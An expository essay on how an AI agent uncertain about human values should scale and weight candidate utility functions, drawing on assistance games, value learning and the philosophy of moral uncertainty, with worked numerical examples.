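# How an agent uncertain about human values should scale and weight candidate utility functions

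## Utility functions and agents that are uncertain about human values

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the usual rule is to choose the option whose outcomes have the highest number on average. Designers of artificial agents have also used utility functions to handle uncertainty about what people value. One approach is to give an agent several utility functions, each a guess at what humans value, assign a probability to each guess, and have the agent average over the guesses as well as the outcomes. Moral philosophers have arrived at the same calculation by asking how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct.

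### What a utility function measures

An outcome is a way things might turn out, described fully enough to include everything that matters to the chooser. An option is anything the agent can choose. It may be a single act, or it may be a policy, meaning a rule that settles in advance what the agent will do in each situation it might meet. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and every option amounts to a lottery once the agent has probabilities for what would follow from it. Write P(o | x) for the probability of outcome o if the agent chooses option x, and u(o) for the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of x is then the sum, over all outcomes,

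EU(x) = Σₒ P(o | x) · u(o).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The umbrella would keep her dry, but she would have to carry it. If staying dry with the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has 10, then taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it, even though both sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order. Utilities must therefore represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

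John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained in 1944 where the spacing comes from. They proved that if someone's preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions, there is a utility function that matches them, meaning that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A common modern version has four conditions. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in place of A. Philosophers dispute these conditions, including completeness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,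 there may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's.

To apply the construction to the walker, we assign 0 to getting wet and 1 to walking free and dry, then find the gamble between those two outcomes that she likes exactly as much as carrying the umbrella for certain. On the first set of utilities, she is indifferent when the gamble gives her a one-half chance of walking free and dry, because 5 is halfway from 0 to 10. On the second set, that chance is one third, because 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8. The verdicts differ because her actual chance of walking free and dry, given the weather, is 0.4, which is below one half but above one third. Her preferences determine the indifference point, but the 0 and 1 are arbitrary, since any other pair of numbers in the same order would work.

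The theorem therefore determines the utility function u only up to a positive affine transformation, so u can be replaced by v = a·u + b for any positive number a and any constant b. Because the probabilities add up to one, the expected utility of an option x under v is a·EU(x) + b, and v ranks every option as u does. The number a is the scale factor, and b sets the zero point.

The zero point and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary in the same way. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. The conversion does not change which of two days is hotter, and the step from 10 °C to 30 °C is still twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C (36 degrees against 18 in Fahrenheit). It does change whether 20 °C is "twice" 10 °C, since the Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50, so that statement has no meaning beyond the choice of scale.

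Two thermometers respond to the same physical quantity, so a fixed formula converts one's readings into the other's. But if a utility function represents only one person's preferences, no such formula converts one person's utilities into another's. Alice's utility of 10 need not equal Bob's utility of 10, just as an A in differential equations need not equal an A in basket weaving, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

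### Agents with a pool of utility functions

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an early design for an agent that learns its goal. It criticized reinforcement learning, in which designers train an agent to collect a numerical reward. According to *Value learning*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Dewey objected that an agent can maximize the reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to represent. He proposed instead to give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions", each with a probability that depends on the agent's interactions with the world so far.

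Each function in the pool is a candidate utility function, or hypothesis, and the probability that the agent gives to it is the agent's credence in that hypothesis. The decision rule is to choose the option x that maximizes

Σᵢ pᵢ · uᵢ(x) = p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + … + pₙuₙ(x).

Here x is any option open to the agent, and i runs over the n hypotheses. The agent's credence in hypothesis i is pᵢ, and the credences are nonnegative and sum to one. The utility of option x if hypothesis i is correct is uᵢ(x). When the agent is also unsure what x would lead to, uᵢ(x) is an expected utility, computed by the earlier formula. The sum is then a weighted average of expected utilities, called expected expected utility.

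Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, wrote the rule so that the credences can vary between possible worlds, since the agent will hear different things from its programmers in different worlds. His example, modelled on an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, is an agent that gives 50% credence to the hypothesis that cakes are valuable and 50% to the hypothesis that deaths are. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Baking scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and killing scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent kills, at least if one cake on the cake hypothesis counts as much as one death on the death hypothesis.

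The best-known version of the idea gives the human an active part. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function by watching their behaviour. The paper identifies two flaws in using this method to give robots the right goals. A robot that adopted the inferred function as its own would want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have coffee. The standard method also assumes that the robot watches while a human expert performs the task efficiently, which leaves no room for teaching or questions.

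Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' remedy is a game for two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, but both players know the probability distribution it is drawn from. At each step both players act, the state of the world changes, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their two actions and θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to store the rest of the history.

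That belief is a posterior, the agent's credence after taking evidence into account. To compute it with Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each credence by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and a robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A human who can make two items makes two staples if θ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. After she makes two staples, the robot spreads its credence evenly over the values from 0 to one third, with a mean of one sixth. The robot can produce 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At the mean these are worth 75, 15 and 50, so it makes staples.

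The same paper proves that once the robot has nothing more to learn, the best it can do is act on the mean. The reason applies to any pool of hypotheses. If the credences are fixed, the sum Σᵢ pᵢ · uᵢ(x) is just another function of x, so the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain of that averaged function. Its uncertainty makes a further difference only when it can still ask, watch or wait, and then much depends on its model of the human. Someone who simply maximized her own immediate reward would make one of each item only at θ = 0.5. In the optimal solution of the game, she does so whenever θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55, giving up a little reward to inform the robot. A robot that assumed she was maximizing immediate reward would draw the wrong conclusion from her choices.

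Researchers now call such designs assistance games, and since 2016 they have mostly worked on making them solvable. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of possible goals from about ten in earlier experiments to more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in a Minecraft task where an assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game.

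The basic set-up has changed less. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human still knows the objective and the robot still starts without knowing it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) replaces a list of hypotheses with a probability distribution over whole utility functions, but its first model of the human still uses a single numerical utility, which assumes that her preferences are complete.

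### Uncertainty between moral theories

Someone with £20 to spend could eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know all of this and still not know whether she is obliged to give the money away. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use the case to introduce their subject, which is uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters as opposed to uncertainty about empirical facts. They suppose that the person has some credence in each of several moral theories and that each theory assesses her options by their choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. The rule they defend is "maximize expected choice-worthiness". Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, writes the quantity out as

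EC(A) = Σⱼ P(Tⱼ) · cTⱼ(A),

where P(Tⱼ) is the credence in theory Tⱼ and cTⱼ(A) is the choice-worthiness of option A according to that theory. Put pᵢ for the credence and uᵢ for the choice-worthiness function, and this is the robot's rule, letter for letter.

Makins applies expected choice-worthiness to the case of a lottery winner who wants to give her money away. She has 40 per cent credence in an impartial theory that assigns a choice-worthiness of 1,000 to giving to a malaria charity and 10 to giving to her family. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory of special obligations that assigns 40 to the charity and 60 to her family. The expected choice-worthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for her family. By this measure, she should give to the charity, even though she thinks her family probably has the better claim.

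MacAskill and colleagues argue for averaging over theories, rather than acting on the most likely one, partly because which theory is most likely can depend on how theories are counted. In their example, Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40 per cent in a view that forbids it. If she acts on the most likely theory, she kills. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and divides her 60 per cent equally between them. The view that forbids killing is now the most likely, so she must refrain, though nothing of moral importance has changed. A weighted sum avoids this problem if both versions give her options the same values as the undivided theory did, because 0.3u + 0.3u = 0.6u.

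Their other argument concerns stakes. Susan, a doctor, is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, yet a person who always followed her favourite theory, or always took the option most likely to be right, would never choose it. The argument assumes that "extremely wrong" on one view outweighs "slightly wrong" on the other, which some philosophers deny anyone can judge. MacAskill and colleagues therefore apply the rule only to theories that can be compared with one another and that each measure choice-worthiness on a scale where the sizes of the differences are meaningful, the kind of scale that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem yields. Some moral views have no such scale. Makins gives the example of the Ten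 Commandments, which forbid coveting a neighbour's wife without assigning a number to how wrong it is.

The robot and the morally uncertain person use the same formula for different questions. The person holds all the rival theories in her own mind and is uncertain about the answer to a moral question. She has no record of results against which to test her past moral judgements, so she adjusts her credences in response to arguments and intuitions. The robot is guessing at what someone else values. It can watch that person and ask them questions, and it doesn't need an opinion on what is truly right. Armstrong explicitly uses "moral fact" to mean only a fact that the agent's programming treats as relevant to its values.

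Watching the human helps the robot set its credences, but it does much less to set the scale of its hypotheses, since the choices of a person who maximizes expected utility exactly fit u and 10u equally well. So the designers have set the scale themselves. In the office-supplies game, the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to one on every hypothesis. In the Minecraft task of Laidlaw and colleagues, a correct block earns one point whichever house the human has in mind, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. These conventions are reasonable for staples and houses, but rival accounts of what people value have no agreed unit. The decision rule adds u₁(x) to u₂(x), which makes sense only if both are in a common unit. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not supply one, because it applies to each hypothesis separately.

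## Why the choice of scale changes what the agent does

Suppose an assistant has to choose one of five plans for running a care home. Its designers have given it two hypotheses about what people want from the home. Hypothesis 1, with credence 0.72, is that only the residents' comfort matters. Hypothesis 2, with credence 0.28, is that only their privacy matters, and each plan either keeps it or doesn't. The last two columns of the table give the expected expected utility of each plan, first with privacy scored as 0 or 1 and then with privacy scored as 0 or 10.

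| Plan | Comfort (hypothesis 1) | Privacy (hypothesis 2) | Average, privacy worth 1 | Average, privacy worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 5.32 | 7.84 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 3.88 | 6.40 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.80 |

The assistant chooses A on the first scoring and B on the second. But the two scorings of privacy represent the same preferences, because one is the other multiplied by ten.

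### The threshold between plan A and plan B

Plan B is better than C, D and E on hypothesis 1 and at least as good on hypothesis 2. B therefore scores higher than all three as long as hypothesis 1 has any weight, so the agent only has to choose between A and B.

Let r be the scale factor of hypothesis 2 divided by the scale factor of hypothesis 1. If we leave the comfort scores as they are, r is the number of comfort points that count for as much as keeping the residents' privacy. Plan A then has an average of 0.72 × 10 = 7.2, and plan B has 0.72 × 7 + 0.28 × r = 5.04 + 0.28r. Plan A wins if 0.28r is less than 2.16, which means

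r < 0.72 × 3 / 0.28 ≈ 7.71.

Plan B is better above 7.71, and the two plans tie at exactly 7.71. The 3 in the formula is the comfort residents lose if the assistant picks B over A. The credences give the probability that privacy is what matters, but the assistant can't use them to work out whether privacy would then be worth five comfort points or fifty.

The same algebra works for any number of hypotheses. Multiply each utility function uᵢ by a scale factor kᵢ and add a constant bᵢ. The average for option x becomes

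Σᵢ pᵢ · (kᵢuᵢ(x) + bᵢ) = Σᵢ (pᵢkᵢ) · uᵢ(x) + Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ.

The last term is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. For example, adding 100 to every privacy score (on the 0-or-1 scale) raises A from 7.2 to 35.2 and B from 5.32 to 33.32, so A stays ahead by 1.88. Constants matter under some more cautious rules, such as judging each plan by its lowest score on any hypothesis.

In the remaining term, credence and scale factor appear only as the product pᵢkᵢ, the weight of the hypothesis. The agent chooses plan B when hypothesis 2 has more than three times the weight of hypothesis 1. The designers could reach that threshold by raising r from 1 to 7.71 with the credences unchanged, or by leaving r at 1 and raising the credence in hypothesis 2 from 0.28 to 0.75. Justifying the higher credence would take a good deal of evidence, whereas a programmer could raise r far enough just by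 deciding to score privacy out of ten. With a large enough r, even a very improbable hypothesis would determine which plan the agent chooses.

### Humans, chickens and elephants

People can easily choose a scale without noticing, because saying what one thing is worth in terms of another already sets a unit. Suppose an agent considers it equally likely that a human life is worth one chicken life and that it is worth a million chicken lives.

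If the agent takes a human life as its unit, a chicken is worth either 1 or 0.000001, and the average is just over 0.5, so a human is worth about two chickens. If it takes a chicken life as its unit, a human is worth either 1 or 1,000,000, and the average is about 500,000 chickens. An agent choosing between saving one human and saving a thousand chickens would save the chickens on the first calculation and the human on the second. Switching from the first unit to the second multiplies the million-to-one hypothesis's scale factor by a million and doesn't change the other hypothesis's.

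Using dollars as the common unit is itself a choice of scale. One can ask how much one would pay to save a human, and how much to save a chicken, on each hypothesis, and these questions may well have answers. But averaging those answers assumes that a dollar matters equally whichever hypothesis is true.

*Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on the site Reducing Suffering, discusses the problem at greater length. In its example, two elephants and one human are about to suffer temporary pain, and you can press one button to spare the human or another to spare the elephants, but not both. You give 50 per cent credence to the view that every animal counts equally and 50 per cent to the view that animals count in proportion to their number of neurons. You assume that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, a figure Tomasik knew was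 out of date but kept for the example.

If sparing the human is assigned a value of 1, sparing the two elephants is worth 2 on the first view and ½ on the second. The average is 1.25, which favors sparing the elephants. If sparing the two elephants is assigned a value of 1 instead, sparing the human is worth ½ on the first view and 2 on the second. The average is again 1.25, but now it favors sparing the human. This resembles an older puzzle in which you hold one of two envelopes and know only that one contains twice as much money as the other. A careless calculation makes the other envelope seem worth 1.25 times yours, whichever you hold.

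Tomasik argues that factual uncertainty does not cause this trouble. Suppose you are sure that what matters is the firing of neurons in certain pleasure centres of the brain. You have measured the amount in one human and called it 1, but you think the amount in two elephants is equally likely to be ½ or 2. The elephants' expected value is then 1.25, compared with 1 for the human. Using the elephants as the unit instead gives the same verdict, as long as you keep track of the absolute amounts, because every number refers to the same physical quantity.

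With two moral views there is no such quantity. If both views assign the human a value of 1, the elephants have an expected value of 1.25 and the human has 1. But you can multiply every value on the neuron-counting view by 1,000 without changing how that view ranks the options, and then the human has an expected value of 500.5 and the elephants have 251. Tomasik concludes that an average over moral weights always contains an arbitrary assumption about scale.

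These calculations matter to people deciding how much to spend on animal welfare. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, a later reply to Tomasik, agrees that the results can differ radically with the choice of common unit, and adds that animals tend to get a higher priority when the unit is human welfare than when it is animal welfare. This happens in the chicken example because, in human units, a hypothesis on which chickens matter very little can only bring their value close to zero, so the hypothesis on which they matter a lot largely determines the average. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* accepts that some ways of averaging are illegitimate, but denies that the objection applies to the Moral Weights Project, an attempt to estimate how much welfare different animals are capable of. By Tomasik's own distinction, whether it applies depends on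 whether the project's hypotheses are rival estimates of a single quantity or rival views about what to value.

The difficulty can arise even without competing moral theories or disagreement about which outcomes are better. In an example Tomasik takes from AlexMennen, you know how you rank three outcomes but not how far apart they are. The gap between worst and best is either twice or ten times the gap between worst and middle, with equal credence. You can have the middle outcome for certain or a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the best and an 80 per cent chance of the worst. If the worst is set at 0 and the middle at 1, the gamble averages 1.2, so it is better than the certain outcome. If the worst is set at 0 and the best at 1, the middle outcome averages 0.3 and the gamble 0.2, so the certain outcome is better.

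### When the average makes sense

Computer scientists encountered this problem when designing software that makes decisions for a user whose utility function it doesn't fully know. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) pointed out that averaging over possible utility functions makes decisions sensitive to exactly how each function is written down. He used the basic axioms of decision theory to examine when this rule is sensible. He also noted that probability distributions over utility functions are central to games with incomplete information, in which players don't know one another's payoffs, so the question extends beyond software for individual users.

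The axioms can supply a common scale if we apply them to lotteries whose prizes are pairs of an outcome and a hypothesis, such as "the home adopts plan B, and privacy is what matters". If someone's preferences among these lotteries meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a single utility function represents them, with the same unit and zero point under every hypothesis. If her preferences within each hypothesis also match uᵢ, this function must equal kᵢuᵢ + bᵢ under that hypothesis, and her preferences across hypotheses fix the ratios between the scale factors kᵢ. The average then makes sense for the same reason that ordinary expected utility does.

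For the care home, a designer could find r by deciding how probable it would have to be that privacy is what matters before they switched from plan A to plan B. If that probability is q, the expected loss of comfort from switching, (1 − q) × 3, equals the expected gain in privacy, q × r, so r = 3(1 − q)/q. The actual credence that privacy is what matters is 0.28. A designer who sets q at one half therefore gets an r of 3 and should choose A, while one who sets q at one quarter gets an r of 9 and should choose B. This value of r comes from the designer's judgement about how to act under uncertainty, not from watching the residents.

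Preference elicitation, the practice of asking people questions to work out their utilities, usually stays within a single hypothesis. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) score the best outcome as 1 and the worst as 0, then use gambles between the two to place every other outcome, much as the walker's indifference point placed carrying the umbrella. This works well for finding the shape of one utility function. Averaging several such functions, though, requires assuming that the gap between best and worst is equally important on all of them. In AlexMennen's example that assumption favours the sure thing, and the user's answers about such gambles could not confirm or refute it.

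Recent work still fixes the scale by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a person's preferences as a list of weights on features of an outcome. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the preferences unchanged, so the paper scales the weights to sum to one or, where it is more convenient, scales them so that their squares sum to one. It treats the two conventions as equivalent, which is correct for describing one person's preferences.

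Scalings that are equivalent for a single utility function can lead to different choices when an agent averages several. Suppose an agent is equally unsure whether only the first of two features matters or both matter equally. If the weights must sum to one, the two candidates are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and their average is (0.75, 0.25). If the squares of the weights must sum to one, the candidates are (1, 0) and about (0.707, 0.707), and their average is about (0.854, 0.354). Now suppose the agent can have either one unit of the first feature or 2.7 units of the second. If the weights sum to one, it chooses the first feature, by 0.75 to 0.675. If the squares sum to one, it chooses the second, by about 0.955 to 0.854.

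### Why choices cannot separate probability from scale

We can't discover an agent's scale factors just by studying what it does. Economists call the obstacle state-dependent utility, which means that the value of a prize depends on the state of the world. Suppose a woman will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if war breaks out. If a dollar matters to her equally in war and peace, she thinks war has a probability of 40 per cent. But if money would be worth only half as much to her in wartime, the same price implies a probability of about 57 per cent. We can't tell from her bets alone which description is right.

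For an agent with several candidate utility functions, the hypotheses take the place of war and peace. An assistant might have a credence of 0.28 in the privacy hypothesis and a scale factor r of 9. The privacy hypothesis then has a weight of 0.28 × 9 = 2.52, which is 3.5 times the other hypothesis's weight of 0.72. A second assistant with a credence of about 0.78 in the privacy hypothesis and an r of 1 would have the same ratio of weights. The two assistants would make the same choice from any list of plans, even though only the second thinks the privacy hypothesis is probably true.

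The assistants would keep making the same choices as they learned, if their scale factors stayed fixed. Suppose they hear a complaint from a resident that is four times as likely if privacy is what matters. Bayes' rule multiplies each assistant's odds on hypothesis 2 by four, which raises both ratios of weights from 3.5 to 14. But before the complaint, the second assistant would have forecast a higher chance of hearing one. So we can infer an agent's credence from an honest forecast, and then its scale factors from its choices.

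That helps someone studying a finished agent more than someone building one. The designers can look up both numbers in their own code. They need to know which r to write there, and they can't determine that by setting the credences more carefully.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A deeper argument for averaging might also determine the weights. The best-known candidate is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about how a society should combine its members' preferences. Tomasik regards comparing moral views as the same problem as comparing different people's utilities, and the theorem carries over if we replace people with hypotheses.

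It then has three premises. The ranking of lotteries on each hypothesis meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The agent's own preferences among lotteries meet them too. And if two lotteries are equally good on every hypothesis, the agent is indifferent between them. It follows that the agent's utility function has the form

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where the w's and c are constants. If the agent also prefers any lottery that is better on one hypothesis and no worse on the rest, we can take all the w's to be positive.

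By the third premise, the agent's utility for a lottery can depend only on that lottery's utilities under the various hypotheses. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, the combined lottery's utility under each hypothesis is the average of the original two lotteries' utilities, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The agent's own utility averages in the same way, so it must be a weighted sum of the utilities under the hypotheses, plus a constant.

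Harsanyi's premises are easier to accept here than in their original setting. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities of outcomes. Members of a society often disagree about them, but a single agent uses its own probabilities throughout. One can still object to the second premise. Suppose r is exactly 7.71, so that plans A and B tie. An agent that satisfies Independence must then be indifferent between choosing A and tossing a coin between A and B. Someone who prefers the toss because it gives each side a fair chance has to reject Independence. This objection is serious when the sides are people, who can suffer unfairness, but much weaker when they are hypotheses, most of which describe nobody's actual wishes.

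Harsanyi's theorem is a good reason to add the hypotheses together, but it places almost no limit on their weights. In the care home, any two positive numbers satisfy all the premises. If w₂ is less than three times w₁, the assistant chooses A, and if it is more, the assistant chooses B. Rewriting privacy on a scale of 0 to 10 just divides w₂ by ten. The premises don't mention credences either, so they don't require a more probable hypothesis to have a larger weight.

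### How a prior over rewards sets the scale

Systems that learn rewards often contain a scale that nobody deliberately chose. Let R be a reward function and V(π, R) the total reward that an agent can expect if it follows policy π. That total is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the probability that the policy leads to it (and by a discount if the reward comes late). Because V is a simple sum, averaging it over several possible reward functions gives the same result as computing it once with the average reward function:

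Σⱼ P(Rⱼ | data) · V(π, Rⱼ) = V(π, Σⱼ P(Rⱼ | data) · Rⱼ).

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this fact in 2007, in their Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, to show that planning with the mean reward minimizes the agent's expected loss. Their result assumes, as the office-supplies game does, that the agent has nothing more to learn. Planning with the mean takes far less computation, since the agent solves one problem instead of thousands. But a reward function with large numbers affects the mean more than one with small numbers.

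Suppose the designers of the care-home assistant are unsure how much privacy would matter on hypothesis 2, so they put a prior over r instead of choosing a value. If a person cared only about privacy and maximized exactly, their choices would fit every value of r equally well. Observing those choices would not change the prior, so the assistant would plan with the prior mean of r.

Suppose they think r lies between 1 and 20. If they spread their credence evenly over that interval, the mean is 10.5 and the assistant chooses plan B. If they spread it evenly over the logarithm of r, so that r is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, the mean is 19/ln 20, or about 6.3, and the assistant chooses plan A. Statisticians use both distributions to express ignorance about a quantity.

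In the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, the robot's choice also depends on how the values are scaled. Suppose the robot spreads its credence evenly over values of θ from 0.01 to 0.99 and must choose between 90 paperclips, 90 staples and 50 of each before it has seen the human do anything. When the two values add up to one, the options have expected values of 45, 45 and 50, so the robot makes 50 of each. If a staple is always worth 1 and a paperclip is worth θ/(1 − θ), the average paperclip is worth about 3.7 staples, and the robot makes 90 paperclips. If a paperclip is always worth 1 and a staple is worth (1 − θ)/θ, the robot makes 90 staples. Its beliefs about how many staples the human would trade for a paperclip are the same in all three cases.

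## Whether there is a correct common scale

The care-home assistant should choose plan B only if keeping the residents' privacy is worth more than about 7.71 points of comfort. Designers can write the right number into the code only if there is one, and many philosophers deny that there is. James Hudson in 1989, Edward Gracely in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in 2014 all held that we can never compare how much is at stake on different moral theories. According to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, John Broome thinks such comparisons are almost never possible, so expected value theory can rarely help someone who is uncertain about value.

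### The argument that no scale is correct

The sceptics' argument has four premises. First, averaging over theories requires comparing how much is at stake on each. Second, a theory amounts to a ranking of options and of gambles between them, and a ranking determines a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. Third, each theory ranks options by its own standards, so a theory on which only comfort matters doesn't specify how much privacy would matter if the theory were false. Fourth, nothing outside the theories determines how to convert between their units. The sceptics conclude that "privacy on hypothesis 2 matters as much as five points of comfort on hypothesis 1" isn't true and that reflection couldn't make it true.

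Sceptics draw different practical lessons from this. Gustafsson and Torpman recommend acting on the theory one finds most probable, the rule that ran into trouble when Sophie split utilitarianism into two versions. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden tentatively concludes that no important sense of "ought" depends on a person's uncertainty about basic moral facts.

Hedden's main example is a person who is sure that only happiness matters but unsure whether to maximize total or average happiness. She can adopt a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness, from x to x/2. Total happiness rises by 6 billion x, while the average falls by x/2. If she uses total and average happiness as her two utility functions without rescaling them, she should adopt the policy unless her credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion.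 Hedden thinks this is crazy. She could multiply average happiness by some large number, but whatever number she chooses, her choice will follow average utilitarianism when the possible increase in population is small and total utilitarianism when it is large. Hedden finds nothing in either theory that determines where the switch should happen.

Symmetry might supply a scale without help from either theory. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, considers two utility functions that contain the same list of values but attach them to different options. The agent can treat them as a single utility function and be unsure which option goes with which value, which is ordinary uncertainty about consequences that expected utility can handle. In the comments, owencb suspected that the argument relied on a hidden assumption, and guessed that it lay in how Armstrong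 had paired the options with their labels. Armstrong replied that any other pairing leads to the same recommendation.

The suspicion still seems right to me in substance, if not in detail, because the assumption comes in earlier, when one rescales the functions to make their values coincide. Suppose A and B were the only plans for the care home. Their comfort scores are 10 and 7, and their privacy scores are 0 and 1. Subtracting 7 from the comfort scores and dividing by 3 gives both functions the same two values, 0 and 1, and sets r at 3. If the plans differed by only 0.01 points in comfort, the same procedure would set r at 0.01, and losing all privacy would count for no more than losing 0.01 points of comfort.

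### Matching theories where they agree

Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, called the difficulty the "Problem of Value Difference Comparison". His solution, which Hedden examines at length, was to find three outcomes that all the theories rank in the same order, with the same ratio between the two gaps in value, and then give each outcome the same number on every theory. For example, total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds that contain a single person. On both theories, a happiness of 10 is better than 4, which is better than 2, and the gap from 10 to 4 is three times the gap from 4 to 2. Assigning these worlds the values 10, 4 and 2 on both theories fixes the rest of each utility function.

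The two theories agree in the same way about worlds with two equally happy people. If we match them in the one-person worlds, the two-person worlds are worth 20, 8 and 4 on total utilitarianism but 10, 4 and 2 on average utilitarianism. The method requires those numbers to be equal as well, so it contradicts itself. Gustafsson and Torpman noticed the same problem independently, and Sepielli gave up the method.

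The choice of which world to match makes an enormous difference. In a world of n people, one more unit of happiness for everybody adds n to the total and 1 to the average, so matching the theories there means multiplying average happiness by n. Hedden's population policy then loses n · x/2 on average utilitarianism and still gains 6 billion x on total utilitarianism. An agent should reject the policy if her credence in average utilitarianism is more than

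12 billion / (12 billion + n).

| Population at which the theories match | Credence in average utilitarianism needed to reject the policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | all but about 1 in 12 billion |
| 6 billion (before the policy) | more than 2/3 |
| 24 billion (after the policy) | more than 1/3 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | more than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |

If total and average utilitarianism are scaled to match in a one-person world, total utilitarianism determines nearly every choice, whereas average utilitarianism does if they are matched at 10¹⁰⁰ people. Matching them at the actual population looks like a sensible compromise, but it gives conflicting answers for some policies that change the population. Someone evenly split between the theories should adopt such a policy if she matches them at the population before the change, but reject it if she matches them at the population after.

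Sepielli later suggested looking for agreement about other moral concepts, such as blame. If an act deserves the same blame on two theories, perhaps the reasons against it are equally strong on both. Hedden replies that theories can differ about blame for unrelated reasons. For instance, one theory might imply that nobody has the kind of free will that blame requires.

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for agreement about which things are good and why, rather than for matching ratios. His character Clara is certain that pleasure has value and unsure whether beauty does too. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and call an amount of beauty an aestheton if it would be worth one hedon on the theory that values both. If p is Clara's credence that only pleasure matters, the expected value of an option O is

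EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) · aesthetons(O).

With p at 0.6, a gallery that produces 100 aesthetons is worth 40 hedons to her. The formula assumes that a hedon is worth the same on both theories. Clara can easily accept this, because beauty would be an addition to something she already values. Tarsney notes that the assumption could fail for someone who thinks that pleasure has objective value if hedonism is true, but that value depends only on what people happen to care about if hedonism is false. The assumption also seems to fail for total and average utilitarianism, because an extra unit of happiness has the same value in every world on the total view, but its value shrinks as the population grows on the average view.

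Two hypotheses with nothing in common can become comparable through a third that shares something with each. Tarsney's example is a person who has some credence that only pleasure matters, some that only knowledge matters, and some that both do. The care home case would have the same structure if the designers moved one percentage point of credence from hypothesis 1 to a new hypothesis on which both comfort and privacy matter. Suppose privacy is worth 5 comfort points on the new hypothesis, and each good is worth as much there as on the hypothesis where it stands alone. Then r is 5, plan A averages 7.2 and plan B 6.49, and the assistant chooses A. If privacy is worth 10 comfort points instead, r is 10, plan B averages 7.94, and the assistant chooses B. So a hypothesis with 1 per cent credence can decide which plan the residents get, almost entirely through the exchange rate it sets between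 privacy and comfort. If the designers had two such hypotheses with different rates, the method would give them two values of r and no way to choose between them.

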